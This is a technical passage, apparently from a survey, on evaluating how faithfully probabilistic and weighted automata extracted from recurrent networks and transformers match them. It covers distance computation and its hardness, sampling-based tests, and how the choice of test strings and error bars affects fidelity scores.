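Discarding the long strings without counting them is also a mistake, because a network could match the automaton on short strings, produce overlong ones half the time, and still pass. Agarwal and colleagues restate the test in their 2026 work on reducing transformers to weighted automata. They add a check that rejects if too many samples are longer than $\theta$, but they keep the single threshold. The sample size is also too small, since the formula of Canonne and colleagues multiplies the $k/\log k$ term by $1/\varepsilon^2$ for small $\varepsilon$.

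Counting all the long strings as one extra outcome, instead of discarding them, gives a valid test. This cannot increase the distance between the two distributions, and it shrinks the distance by less than $2\varepsilon/3$ because $Q$ gives the long strings a total probability below $\varepsilon/3$. The same tolerant test then accepts reliably when $\|P - Q\|_1 \leq \varepsilon/3$ and rejects reliably when $\|P - Q\|_1 \geq 5\varepsilon/3$.

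Even so, the test needs many samples. For an automaton with two symbols that ends its string with probability 0.1 at each step, setting $\varepsilon = 0.3$ gives a length limit $\theta$ of 21 and a $k$ of about 4.2 million. Distinguishing a total variation below 0.05 from one above 0.25 then takes hundreds of thousands of strings, again ignoring constant factors. With 20 symbols, $k$ would be about $4 \times 10^{28}$. Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar acknowledge that their method is practical only for small alphabets and distributions in which long strings quickly become rare.

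Bounds that count every possible string are often too pessimistic, because an automaton may put most of its probability on relatively few strings. Canonne and colleagues also give bounds that depend on the known distribution rather than on $k$. These apply to any distribution over the natural numbers, and therefore over strings, since strings can be listed in order. They can be much smaller when the automaton's probability is concentrated on few strings, but they help little when it is spread over a huge number of them, as in the coin automaton from the parity example.

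Formal tests that use only samples are therefore mainly useful when the network returns only text. If its probabilities are available, 2,500 scored strings are enough to estimate the total variation with a standard error of at most 0.01, even with 20 symbols.

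## Can the distance be computed without test strings?

An exact calculation over all strings would avoid sampling error and the risk of missing rare mistakes. Such calculations exist for two automata, because their infinitely many strings lead to only finitely many pairs of states. They mostly fail when one model is a neural network.

### Euclidean distance and KL divergence between automata

Suppose two automata $A$ and $B$ give the string $w$ the probabilities $P_A(w)$ and $P_B(w)$. Their squared Euclidean distance expands into three sums:

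$$\sum_w \big(P_A(w) - P_B(w)\big)^2 = \sum_w P_A(w)^2 - 2\sum_w P_A(w)P_B(w) + \sum_w P_B(w)^2.$$

Every term is a product of two string probabilities, so a product automaton can compute each sum. Its states are pairs of states, one from each original automaton, and its transitions multiply the two original probabilities. For PDFAs, let $S(q, r)$ be the sum of the products over all strings when $A$ starts in state $q$ and $B$ in state $r$. Either the string ends at once, or a symbol $\sigma$ takes the automata to the successor states $q_\sigma$ and $r_\sigma$, so

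$$S(q, r) = A_q(\text{end})\,B_r(\text{end}) + \sum_\sigma A_q(\sigma)\,B_r(\sigma)\,S(q_\sigma, r_\sigma).$$

This gives one linear equation for each pair of states. With one-state automata there is only one equation. Suppose $A$ always uses the network's distribution from context 1 of the three-context example (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), and $B$ always uses the automaton's (0.55, 0.35, 0.10). Then

$$S = \frac{0.10 \times 0.10}{1 - (0.60 \times 0.55 + 0.30 \times 0.35)} = \frac{0.01}{0.565} = 0.01770.$$

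The same formula gives 0.01818 for $A$ paired with itself and 0.01739 for $B$ paired with itself. The squared distance is therefore about 0.00017, and the distance is 0.0132.

*On the Computation of Some Standard Distances between Probabilistic Automata* (Cortes, Mohri and Rastogi) extends this method to all even powers and to automata in which a string can have several paths. In the general case, the time needed to compute the exact Euclidean distance grows with the sixth power of the automata's combined size. The paper also describes a faster approximation that follows the paths step by step until the remaining terms are negligible. The approximation matters for large automata, since two 5,000-state automata have 25 million pairs of states. The algebra doesn't require positive weights, so the method also works for spectral automata with negative weights, provided the sums converge.

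The KL divergence (also called relative entropy) between two PDFAs can also be computed exactly. By the chain rule, the divergence over strings is a sum over prefixes, and all prefixes that lead to the same pair of states have the same next-symbol divergence. The total is therefore the sum, over all pairs, of each pair's divergence times the expected number of visits to it, which comes from another set of linear equations. In the one-state example there are ten visits on average, each with a divergence of 0.0060 nats, for a total of 0.060 nats.

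R. C. Carrasco (1997) studied this calculation in *Accurate computation of the relative entropy between stochastic regular grammars*. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues later gave fast algorithms for deterministic automata in *Efficient Computation of the Relative Entropy of Probabilistic Automata*. In a general probabilistic automaton, a string can have several paths, and its log-probability is then the logarithm of a sum, which does not split into one term per step. Cortes, Mohri and Rastogi report that the computation required in the general case grows faster than any polynomial in the automaton's size.

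The Euclidean distance is easier to compute than to interpret. In a second pair of one-state automata, both end the string with probability 0.01 at each step. Otherwise, one chooses *a* or *b* with equal probability, and the other does the same with *c* or *d*. The only string both can generate is the empty one.

| Distance over whole strings | Similar pair | Almost disjoint pair |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference for any one string | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
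| Euclidean | 0.0132 | 0.0139 |
| Total variation | at most 0.17 | 0.99 |

The Euclidean distance barely distinguishes the pairs, and the largest difference for a single string is larger for the similar pair. Almost all of the second pair's strings are too improbable to affect either measure much. Dividing the Euclidean distance by the first automaton's norm, $\sqrt{\sum_w P_A(w)^2}$, separates the pairs much better, giving 0.10 for the similar pair and 0.99 for the second.

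### Why total variation is harder

Total variation would be more useful, but its formula contains absolute values, which do not expand into products. Lyngsø and Pedersen (2001) prove in *Complexity of Comparing Hidden Markov Models* that total variation is NP-hard to compute for hidden Markov models, which are equivalent to probabilistic automata. No known algorithm therefore computes it in polynomial time. They prove that the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any single string is also NP-hard to compute.

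The proof that Cortes, Mohri and Rastogi give for all odd powers shows where the difficulty comes from. From a graph with $n$ vertices, they build an automaton that gives each list of vertices a whole-number weight. The largest weight equals the size of the graph's largest clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. They then measure the distance from this automaton to $n+1$ simple ones, the $i$-th of which gives every list the weight $i$. If $a_j$ lists have weight $j$, the $p$-th power of the $i$-th distance is

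$$\sum_j a_j\,|i - j|^p.$$

For odd $p$, these $n+1$ equations determine every $a_j$ (after adding a dummy vertex for some values of $n$), and so give the size of the largest clique. Finding that size is NP-hard, so computing the distances is too. The argument fails for $p = 2$ because $(i-j)^2$ expands into a quadratic in $i$, so only three of the equations are independent, however large $n$ is. The automaton in this proof has many paths for each string, so the proof does not apply to PDFAs.

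*On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (2014) notes that even approximating the sum of absolute differences within an additive error is NP-hard. Total variation can still be estimated from 2,500 scored strings, but only to moderate precision, because each further decimal digit takes 100 times as many strings.

*On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (2018) proves the stronger result that no algorithm can always decide whether the distance exceeds a given threshold. For models whose strings always end, adding up the differences over more and more strings still approximates the distance to any desired precision. But if the distance exactly equals the threshold, the calculation can go on forever without giving an answer.

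### An automaton and a recurrent network

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, study the same questions with a network as one of the models. Their networks have one recurrent layer, rational weights and a softmax that uses powers of 2, which keeps the probabilities rational. The activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

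The first theorem is that no algorithm can decide whether such a network is equivalent to a given PDFA. The proof uses an older result that these networks can simulate any Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. The network stores the machine's memory in the digits of its hidden values and advances the machine one step for each symbol the network reads. One hidden unit stays at 0 until the machine halts and then becomes 1.

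The alphabet has only the symbol *a*. Marzouk and de la Higuera connect the halting unit to the output for *a*, so the network assigns probability 1/2 to *a* and 1/2 to ending the string until the machine halts, when the probability of *a* rises to 2/3. A one-state PDFA that always assigns 1/2 to each is therefore equivalent to the network exactly when the machine never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

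So no algorithm can compute any distance exactly for all such pairs, since a distance of zero means equivalence. But the difference between the models can be too small to matter in practice. If the machine halts after 1,000 steps, the models disagree only on strings with at least 1,000 *a*s, which have a total probability of about $10^{-301}$. Any score that weights prefixes by the network's own probabilities would be almost perfect.

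The worst-case score, the largest single-symbol difference over all prefixes, is zero if the machine never halts and at least 1/6 if it does. An algorithm that could always decide whether this score is within 0.1 would therefore solve the halting problem. At least for ReLU networks with unlimited precision, no general algorithm can perform the exact equivalence check that the query learner of Weiss and colleagues replaces with sampling.

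Limiting the comparison to strings of at most $m$ symbols makes it decidable, but Marzouk and de la Higuera show that it is still EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. They write $m$ in binary in their proof, so a short input can require a very large number of steps. If $m is small and the alphabet has one letter, one can check all $m+1$ strings.

### Differences in string probability

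The second group of theorems assumes that the network is consistent, meaning that its string probabilities add up to 1. An algorithm can then decide whether any string's probability differs by more than $c$ between the network and a probabilistic automaton. It goes through the strings one by one and adds up the probability each model gives them. Once both totals reach $1 - c$, no remaining string has a probability above $c$ under either model, so no remaining difference can exceed $c$.

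Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, cites a proof that no algorithm can decide whether a given ReLU network is consistent. The LSTMs in Weiss and colleagues' experiments, however, are consistent. An LSTM's hidden values stay between −1 and 1, so the softmax always gives the end of the string at least some fixed positive probability, and the strings end with probability 1.

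Going through all strings in order of length is slow, but a search can skip most of them. A string is never more probable than any of its prefixes, so the search can drop a prefix once its probability is at most $c$ under both models. For $c = 0.01$, this leaves fewer than 200 prefixes at each length.

This is still no general solution, because Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that the problem is NP-hard even for strings up to a fixed length. They reduce it from 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for $n$ variables satisfies all of a list of clauses, each involving three variables. A string of $n$ bits represents a choice. The automaton picks a clause at random, reads the bits and keeps track of whether they satisfy the clause. After $n$ bits, in one version of the construction, it ends the string with probability 0.8 if they do and 0.2 if they don't. The network ignores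 what it reads and always gives each bit probability 0.4 and the end 0.2. For a string of $n$ bits, the difference in probability is

$$0.6 \times 0.4^n \times (\text{share of clauses satisfied}),$$

so finding the largest difference reveals whether all the clauses can be satisfied together.

With 20 variables, the largest possible difference is about $7 \times 10^{-9}$. The hard cases therefore involve differences far smaller than a fidelity score is likely to measure, so the quick search for $c = 0.01$ does not contradict the theorem. The network is equivalent to a one-state PDFA, the simplest kind, and all the difficulty comes from the automaton's random choice of clause, which gives each string many paths. The theorem therefore does not show that comparing a network with a PDFA is hard.

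### Finite precision

Real computers remove the first obstacle in principle because they store each number with a fixed number of bits, while the undecidability proof relies on hidden values with unlimited digits to hold the machine's memory. A recurrent network with $N$ hidden values of $b$ bits has at most $2^{Nb}$ internal states, so it is itself a PDFA, and the exact methods for comparing two automata apply. But 100 values of 32 bits allow up to $2^{3200}$ states (about $10^{963}$), which is too many to list.

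Finite precision doesn't remove the NP-hardness. Marzouk and de la Higuera point out that their memoryless network needs only a few bits, and that the same proof works for LSTMs and GRUs.

### The spectral norm

Another approach is to find the best automaton of a given size, with a guarantee on its error. Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2022), in *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case*, measure the error using the Hankel matrix, the table of string values used in spectral extraction. Let $H$ be the original model's matrix and $G$ the automaton's. The spectral norm $\|H - G\|$ is the largest factor by which $H - G$ can stretch a vector.

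This norm is an upper bound on the Euclidean distance, and therefore on the difference for any single string, because the matrix's column for the empty suffix lists the differences for all strings. It does not bound total variation in a useful way. For the one-state automata above, the spectral norm is 0.0216 for the similar pair and only 0.0169 for the almost disjoint pair.

The advantage of the spectral norm is that the Adamyan-Arov-Krein (AAK) theorem applies to it. Let $\sigma_0 \geq \sigma_1 \geq \cdots$ be the singular values of $H$, which measure how much each additional state can contribute. No matrix of rank $k$ can be closer to $H$ than $\sigma_k$. Keeping only the $k$ largest singular values reaches this limit, but the result usually is not a Hankel matrix. Its entry for *ab* followed by *a* may differ from its entry for *a* followed by *ba*, although both spell *aba*, so no automaton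 can compute it. The AAK theorem guarantees that some Hankel matrix of rank $k$ also reaches the limit, and this matrix corresponds to an automaton with $k$ states.

For alphabets with one letter, the proof also shows how to construct the automaton. Earlier work by Balle, Lacroce and others turned this construction into an algorithm for a class of weighted automata and extended it to black-box models such as neural networks, where the result becomes optimal only in the limit. But strings over one letter differ only in length, which excludes almost every sequence task of interest. With more letters, the order of the symbols matters and the ordinary theorem no longer applies. Lacroce and colleagues show that weighted automata over larger alphabets satisfy the conditions of a more general theorem, which guarantees that an optimal approximation exists. The proof of the general theorem does not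 show how to find one, and they leave that problem open.

The singular values are still useful without a construction. The singular value $\sigma_k$ of any finite block of the matrix is at most that of the whole matrix. A researcher who has filled such a block for spectral extraction therefore already has a lower bound on the spectral error of every automaton with $k$ states. This bound can show that $k$ states are too few, but not that a particular automaton is faithful.

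### From transformers to weighted automata

Agarwal and colleagues try to extend such guarantees to transformers. Their first theorem covers a single attention layer, which computes a weighted average of vectors $v_i$, one for each symbol so far. The weight of the $i$-th vector is $e^{q \cdot k_i}$, where $k_i$ is a vector called the key and $q$, the query, depends on the newest symbol. For a fixed query, a recurrent network can compute this average by keeping two quantities, the logarithm $g_i$ of the total weight and the average so far:

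$$f_i = \frac{e^{g_{i-1}} f_{i-1} + e^{q \cdot k_i} v_i}{e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{q \cdot k_i}}.$$

This recurrence is correct, although the theorem's output function mistakenly divides by the total weight a second time. A bigger limitation is that the query changes with every new symbol, so each such recurrent network works only for strings that end in a particular symbol. In the theorem's simplified transformer, the query depends only on the last symbol, so a larger recurrent network could keep a separate average for each possible last symbol. With 50,000 tokens and vectors of length 768, this would take about 38 million numbers. In a transformer with more layers, queries in later layers depend on the whole prefix, so this repair no longer works.

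The second theorem concerns spectral extraction from the recurrent network, using all prefixes and suffixes of up to $\theta$ symbols. It has three parts:

- If the table has rank $r$, an automaton with $r$ states matches the network exactly on all strings of up to $\theta$ symbols.
- If the table is only within $\eta$ of a rank-$r$ matrix in the spectral norm, the error on each of these strings is at most $C\eta$, where $C$ depends on $\theta$, $r$ and the number of symbols.
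- If the automaton's errors on these strings add up to at most $\gamma$, and a target distribution gives longer strings a total probability of at most $\delta$, the automaton's distance from the target exceeds the network's by at most $\gamma + 2\delta$.

The second part gives no value for $C$, so nobody can turn measured singular values into a numerical guarantee. The formula for the automaton's matrices divides by the retained singular values, so very small ones could magnify errors, but $C$ does not depend on them. The proof of the third part doesn't account for the values that the automaton assigns to long strings, which can be large for a spectral automaton even if it fits the short strings well.

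The amount of computation is a more immediate problem. Factoring a table with $k$ rows takes about $k^3$ operations, and $k$ grows exponentially with $\theta$. With 50,000 tokens and $\theta = 1$, the table has 2.5 billion cells, and the method needs another table of the same size for each token. With $\theta = 2$, the main table has about $6 \times 10^{18}$ cells. Converting the transformer to a recurrent network does not reduce this computation, because the extraction step uses only the function's values, which the transformer can supply directly.

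Agarwal and colleagues propose checking the result with their identity test. Besides the problem with its thresholds, the test uses a wrong formula for its length limit. The formula uses the automaton's spectral radius $\rho$, which determines how quickly long strings become rare, but divides by $\log(1-\rho)$ instead of $\log \rho$. In the earlier example with an end probability of 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the formula gives a limit of one symbol. However, 81% of the automaton's strings are longer than that, and the limit needs to be 21 symbols.

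The reduction therefore does not yet make any new comparison practical. On a small alphabet it amounts to ordinary spectral extraction, and at the vocabulary size of a large language model nobody could build the tables. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these difficulties kept them from implementing it on real transformers. Researchers still have to estimate an automaton's fidelity to a real network by running both on strings they choose.

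## How does the choice of test strings change the score?

Most fidelity scores are averages over test prefixes. If we sort the prefixes into regions, such as the three contexts of the running example, the average becomes a sum with one term per region:

$$\sum_u \mu(u)\, d\big(N(u), A(u)\big) = \sum_R \mu(R)\, \bar d_R.$$

Here $\mu(R)$ is the share of test positions that fall in region $R$, and $\bar d_R$ is the average disagreement between the two models within it. The choice of test strings determines the shares, but not how much the models disagree after any given prefix. A region that the test never visits adds nothing to the score, however poorly the automaton matches the network there.

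### The same models with different weights

The table shows how the score changes in the three-context example when each context gets a third of the test positions instead of 90%, 9% and 1%. It also includes the one-state baseline, whose distribution is still the network's average under the original shares.

| Score | Two states, original shares | Two states, equal shares | One state, original shares | One state, equal shares |
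|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total variation | 0.055 | 0.203 | 0.029 | 0.218 |
| Mean KL, network to automaton (nats) | 0.012 | 0.216 | 0.010 | 0.248 |
| WER | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| NDCG, $k = 2$ | 0.994 | 0.871 | 0.996 | 0.881 |

With equal shares, the two-state automaton's mean KL divergence is 17 times as high, even though neither model has changed. Other shares could put its mean total variation anywhere from 0.05 (its value in context 1) to 0.50 (its value in context 3).

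The new weights also change which automaton has the lower total variation and KL divergence. The one-state automaton is lower on both with the original shares, but the two-state automaton is lower with equal shares because it is closer to the network in contexts 2 and 3. The one-state automaton scores better on WER and NDCG in both cases.

A score computed with equal shares measures something different from one computed with the original shares, and is no more correct. Either score is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which shares they used.

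### Where the test strings come from

Held-out data are strings that people collected for the network's task but did not use for training. They weight each prefix by how often it occurs in the data, which suits a network that will later read similar data. They give little or no weight to the network's own mistakes. For example, a clean test set contains no strings that break the rules of the language, even if the network puts 5% of its probability on such strings. The effect on the score can still be small. For each of the five difficult PAutomaC languages, Ayache and colleagues' best NDCG differs by at most 0.007 between the competition's test strings and strings from the network, even though two of those networks had learned their languages poorly.

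Strings sampled from the network include its mistakes in proportion to how often it makes them. Most of the weight falls on short prefixes, because every string has them and few strings are long. When strings end with probability 0.1 at each position, as in the example, 65% of the test positions are among the first ten of their string and only 0.5% come after the fiftieth. If an automaton's predictions slowly diverged from the network's over long strings, the score would hardly change.

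When test strings are sampled from the automaton, the score gives extra weight to strings the automaton produces too often and none to strings it cannot produce. Weiss and colleagues sample from both the automaton and the network when they check a finished automaton during extraction, but only from the network when they compute the final scores.

Uniform random strings, in which every symbol is equally likely at every position, need no data or generator, but with a large alphabet almost all of them are nonsense. If 5 of 33 symbols are plausible at each position, a random string of ten symbols has about 6 chances in a billion of being plausible throughout. The score therefore mostly measures how well the automaton matches the network's outputs on strings that never occur in training or use.

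Testing all strings up to some length resembles uniform sampling if every string counts equally. With four symbols, about three quarters of the strings have the maximum length. Agreement on all of them does not by itself guarantee agreement on longer strings. *Tensorized Automata* (2026) counts how many learned automata agree with a true language on every word of up to six symbols, then separately compares them with the smallest correct automaton to establish agreement on all words. This is possible because two ordinary finite automata with $m$ and $n$ states must agree everywhere if they agree on all strings of up to $m + n - 2$ symbols, but no such length is known for a trained network.

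### Exhaustive sets weighted by probability

An exhaustive set is more useful if each string counts in proportion to its probability. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) scores small recurrent networks this way. They train the networks on six artificial languages to test whether favoring networks with short descriptions helps the networks learn the exact rules. They avoid sampled test strings because a sample may miss improbable strings to which a network gives far too little probability. They measure accuracy against a known grammar, but the same method would measure fidelity if the strings were weighted by the source network's probabilities.

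The exhaustive sets revealed errors that didn't show up on the training strings. For a small fragment of English, the search with no penalty on network size, only a generous cap, chose a network whose log-loss was 4% below the theoretical optimum on the training sample but 39% above it on the exhaustive set. Most of that gap is probably due to overfitting, so we can't infer from it how much of the error a fresh sample would have missed.

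The weights can still hide a serious error. In one of the languages, each string is $n$ *a*s followed by $n$ *b*s, and each value of $n$ is 0.7 times as likely as the one before. One network gave zero probability to the correct next symbol in at least one test string, which made its log-loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replace such zeros with $10^{-10}$, so each adds 33 bits to the loss. With this change, the network's score was only 0.2% above the optimum of 2.94 bits. The strings it got wrong therefore have a total probability of at most about 0.02%. The strings with $n \geq 25$ have about that total probability, so a network could reject all of them and still get this score.

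The exhaustive set of matched-bracket strings also has a length limit of ten symbols, while training strings can have up to 200. A network that handled the short strings perfectly and failed on every longer one would therefore get a perfect score. Under the published grammar, only 4.5% of strings are longer than ten symbols, but they contain 44% of all the brackets. The optimum is 1.77 bits for the test set and 2.75 bits for the full language.

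For a source network, listing strings in order of probability makes more sense than listing them in order of length. The listing can stop when the remaining probability is small, and that known remainder limits how much the untested strings could change any score between 0 and 1. Spieker and colleagues did something similar when they followed every sufficiently likely path through their GPT-2 model.

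### Equal weight for each state

To stop common prefixes from dominating the score, a researcher might average the disagreement within each automaton state and then average over the states. This fails in the three-context example. The state shared by contexts 1 and 3 has a mean total variation of 0.055, since most of its visits come from context 1, and the state for context 2 has 0.06. The overall score rises only from 0.055 to 0.057, and the mean KL divergence falls from 0.012 to 0.010 nats. WER rises from 0.10 to 0.51, but because of the near-tie in context 2 rather than the serious error in context 3. The automaton merged contexts 1 and 3 by mistake, so averaging by state cannot separate them. The prefixes need to be grouped another way, such as by clusters of the network's outputs or by the last few symbols read.

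States make good regions when the automaton is the reference. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, train networks on strings from known probabilistic automata and measure how well the networks learn each part. They point out that the overall KL divergence can make a network look close even if it has failed to learn the part in question, because a good fit elsewhere makes up for it. They therefore split the divergence by state, by symbol or by transition. For a state $q$, the split has the same form as the sum over regions:

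$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_q V(q)\, D(q),$$

where $V(q)$ is the expected number of visits to $q$ per string and $D(q)$ is the average next-symbol divergence on those visits.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues mainly ask how the number of visits to a state in the training data affects $D(q)$. The obvious approach is to generate many automata, train a network on strings from each, and plot the error against the number of visits. They compare this with an experiment in which they control the number of visits. Their sampler draws a set of strings that uses the chosen transitions exactly $N$ times in total and otherwise follows the automaton's probabilities.

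In the controlled experiment on random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols, the error for a symbol fell as the symbol became more common in training. In the uncontrolled data, the error first rose, peaked near 250 occurrences and then fell. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues explain that automata that naturally produce a symbol very rarely tend to be easier to learn, so the uncontrolled plot mixes the effects of frequency and difficulty.

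If an extracted automaton fits well in regions that the extraction sample seldom visited, this doesn't show that the extraction method copes with rare regions, because those regions may be simple. A fair test would keep the source network fixed and change only how often the extraction sample visits a region.

The sampler could also help with scoring by generating test strings that pass through a rarely used transition in an extracted PDFA. Ordinary sampling would have to discard almost every string it drew to collect these. A researcher can then include the results in an ordinary average by weighting them correctly. In the three-context example, 2,000 positions drawn in the original proportions include only about 20 from context 3. A researcher who can recognise the contexts could instead test 667 positions from each and report the three errors separately, then multiply them by 0.90, 0.09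 and 0.01 and add the results to recover the usual mean.

### Searching for counterexamples

A search for counterexamples looks for strings on which the automaton and the network disagree, so it has no fixed test distribution. The largest disagreement it finds is a lower bound on the largest disagreement over all strings. The average over the strings it visits is a poor estimate of typical disagreement, because the search favors strings where disagreement is likely.

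Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, use the network's hidden states to guide such a search. Their networks read a string and return a number between 0 and 1, and the search ends when it finds a string on which the automaton's number differs from the network's by at least 0.05. After reading a string, the weighted automaton holds a vector with one entry per automaton state. Okudono and colleagues use the strings visited so far to fit a regression that predicts this vector from the network's hidden state after the same string.

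The search keeps a queue of candidate strings, starting with the empty string. At each step it takes a candidate and compares the two models' outputs on it. If they agree, it uses the regression to map the network's hidden state into the automaton's space and counts the visited strings that land nearby. If more than $M$ do, it treats the neighbourhood as explored and does not extend the string. Otherwise it adds every one-symbol extension of the string to the queue, giving priority to those that come from unexplored neighbourhoods. It declares the models equivalent when the queue is empty or the next candidate is longer than 20 symbols.

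The learning algorithm uses each counterexample to build a better automaton. Okudono and colleagues generated random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states and 4 to 15 symbols, trained a network to imitate each one, and extracted a new automaton from the network. They compared their method with a breadth-first search, which tries short strings before long ones and stops after a fixed number of strings without a counterexample. The table gives averages over eight combinations of number of states and alphabet size, with five random automata for each. The test strings came from the same uniform distribution as the training strings.

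| Search | Mean squared error (units of $10^{-4}$) | Extraction time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, $M = 2$ | 5.45 | 6,625 |
| Regression, $M = 5$ | 4.40 | 6,394 |
| Breadth-first, 500 strings | 15.9 | 1,778 |
| Breadth-first, 2,000 strings | 6.04 | 4,110 |
| Breadth-first, 5,000 strings | 4.21 | 6,549 |

Given about the same time, the guided search with $M = 5$ did no better than the simple one. A mean squared error of $4.4 \times 10^{-4}$ corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.02 in the output. That is good only if the network's outputs vary by much more than 0.02 from string to string, since an automaton that always returned the average output would have a mean squared error equal to the variance of those outputs.

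Okudono and colleagues then repeated the experiment with restricted strings, in which all occurrences of a symbol must be adjacent. For example, *aabccc* is allowed but *aaba* is not. They trained the networks and tested the automata on these strings. Only about 7 in a billion strings of length 20 over ten symbols satisfy the restriction, so the uniform and restricted test sets share almost no strings.

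On the restricted strings, $M = 2$ had the lowest average error of all the methods, although on uniform strings it was worse than $M = 5$. Its lead over the longest breadth-first search came entirely from the setting with 15 symbols and 20 states. Over the other seven settings, $M = 2$ averaged 6.2 and the breadth-first search 6.1, in the same units as the table. Okudono and colleagues suggest that a more thorough search reaches forbidden strings, where the network's behaviour is arbitrary, and that fitting this behaviour makes the automaton less accurate on allowed strings. They did not test this directly, but they propose limiting the search to strings of the kind used in training.

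Another of their experiments shows how an automaton's apparent quality can depend on the nesting depth of the test strings. They trained a network to score strings of balanced parentheses by nesting depth, a function that no weighted automaton can compute exactly. The automaton extracted with $M = 5$ recognised balanced parentheses only up to depth one, and the one extracted with $M = 15$ up to depth two. Either could look faithful on shallowly nested test strings but would look poor on deeply nested ones.

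### Blind spots shared by extraction and testing

A score can be too high if the test gives little weight to the same prefixes as the extraction method does. In the experiments of Weiss and colleagues, the network's probabilities largely determine what counts at every stage, from the 0.01 cut-off and the weighted averages in each state to the 500-string check and the final scores. The algorithm also processes prefixes in order of probability, so common ones fill its limited table. When the automaton needs a transition for a symbol below the cut-off, the algorithm picks an existing state that seems to match.

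If the algorithm guesses a transition wrongly because it is rare, the check and the final scores will seldom cover it for the same reason. Each choice is sensible if the aim is to match the network's typical output. A good score then shows that the method achieved this aim, but gives almost no information about how well the automaton matches the network on prefixes that every stage seldom covered.

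Strings sampled from the network will reveal the problem when rare symbols are common as a group. Suppose that 20 symbols each have a probability of 0.005 at every position. The algorithm skips them all, although their combined probability is 0.10 and 65% of ten-symbol strings contain at least one. The problem is more dangerous when the skipped symbols have a combined probability of 0.0001 per position, because only one ten-symbol string in 1,000 then contains any of them.

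The later spectral method of Eyraud and Ayache has a milder version of the same problem, because it builds its table from the network's strings. Its better scores on those strings probably reflect a real improvement, but they don't show whether the automaton got better or worse on the uniform random strings that the earlier method used.

One remedy is to test with strings that the extraction method does not favour. For example, a researcher could sample a prefix from the network, add a symbol to which the network assigns low probability, and then sample the rest of the string from the network. Researchers should report the score on these strings separately, because mixing them into the main sample would make the average hard to interpret.

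### Missed regions

Even without a shared blind spot, a finite sample can miss part of the network's behaviour by chance. If one string in 1,000 enters a region, a sample of 500 strings misses it with probability $0.999^{500} = 0.61$, and a sample of 2,000 with probability 0.14. A sample needs about 3,000 strings to have a 95% chance that at least one enters the region.

Missing one such region has little effect on mean total variation. If the strings that enter the region are no longer than other strings, it can add at most 0.001. The effect on mean KL divergence can be much larger. Suppose the network is almost certain of the next symbol throughout these strings and the automaton gives that symbol a smoothed probability of $10^{-12}$. The KL divergence at each position is then 27.6 nats, and the region adds 0.028 nats to the mean, more than twice the total in the three-context example.

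The sample mean is still correct on average. Most samples of 500 strings miss the region and give too low a score, while a sample that includes one such string counts the region twice as heavily as it should. A researcher with only one sample is therefore more likely to get a score that is too low, which makes the automaton look more faithful than it is, than one that is too high. The researcher can't detect this from the standard error, because a sample that misses the region also has too little spread.

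Many rare regions together can matter more than a single one. If there are 100 separate regions, each entered by one string in 1,000, they account for about 10% of the network's strings. A sample of 500 strings misses about 61 of these regions. I. J. Good published a method in 1953, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the share of the network's strings that enter unvisited regions. The method counts the test strings whose region no other test string entered, then divides by the sample size. Here the expected count is about 30, which gives 6%, matching the true share. The estimate requires a definition of the regions but little other work.

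### Error bars

Prefixes from the same string are not independent. If the network enters an unusual context at the third symbol and stays there, all later positions will show the same disagreement. Treating each prefix as an independent test can therefore make a score look much more precise than it is. For example, Weiss and colleagues use 2,000 prefixes for NDCG, which would come from only about 200 strings if a string has ten positions on average.

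A better standard error treats whole strings as the units. Let string $i$ have $m_i$ positions, with different top choices at $d_i$ of them, and let $w = \sum_i d_i / \sum_i m_i$ be the WER. Then, for a reasonably large sample,

$$\mathrm{SE}(w) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (d_i - w\,m_i)^2}}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

The same formula works for mean total variation or KL divergence if $d_i$ is the sum of the distances along the string. Another option is to resample whole strings with replacement many times and see how much the score varies.

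In an extreme version of the three-context example, every string stays in one context throughout. With 200 strings and about 2,000 positions, the usual formula, which treats positions as independent, gives the WER of 0.10 a standard error of 0.007 and a 95% interval of 0.087 to 0.113. The correct standard error is about 0.029, which gives an interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.16. Many differences between extraction methods would then be too small to detect.

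If a sample contains no disagreement, these formulas give a standard error of zero, which is too optimistic. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the network's strings contain a disagreement. The chance that $n$ independent strings contain none is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% when $p$ is more than about $3/n$. So if 500 strings contain no disagreement, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.6% of the network's strings contain one. With 2,000 strings, the limit is 0.15%. Here $n$ has to be the number of strings, not prefixes.

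The bound covers only the kind of disagreement tested. The one-state automaton for SPiCe language 1 passed the check for differences above the tolerance, even though its top choice differed from the network's at 38% of positions.

The bound also assumes a single check, but a query learner corrects its automaton after each failed check and then checks again. On the small artificial languages, the algorithm of Weiss and colleagues passed within three checks. If each check has a 5% chance of passing an automaton with too many errors, the chance that at least one of three does so can reach 14%. In her 1987 paper on L\*, Angluin dealt with this by using a larger sample for each new check.

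### Choosing the automaton on the test strings

Most extraction methods have a setting that controls the size of the automaton. If a researcher tries many sizes and reports the best score on the test strings, that score will partly reflect luck. Weiss and colleagues did this only for the methods they compared with their own, trying six n-gram lengths and up to 65 spectral automata per network. Ayache and colleagues did it for their own method, trying 100 ranks and three table sizes, or up to 300 automata per language.

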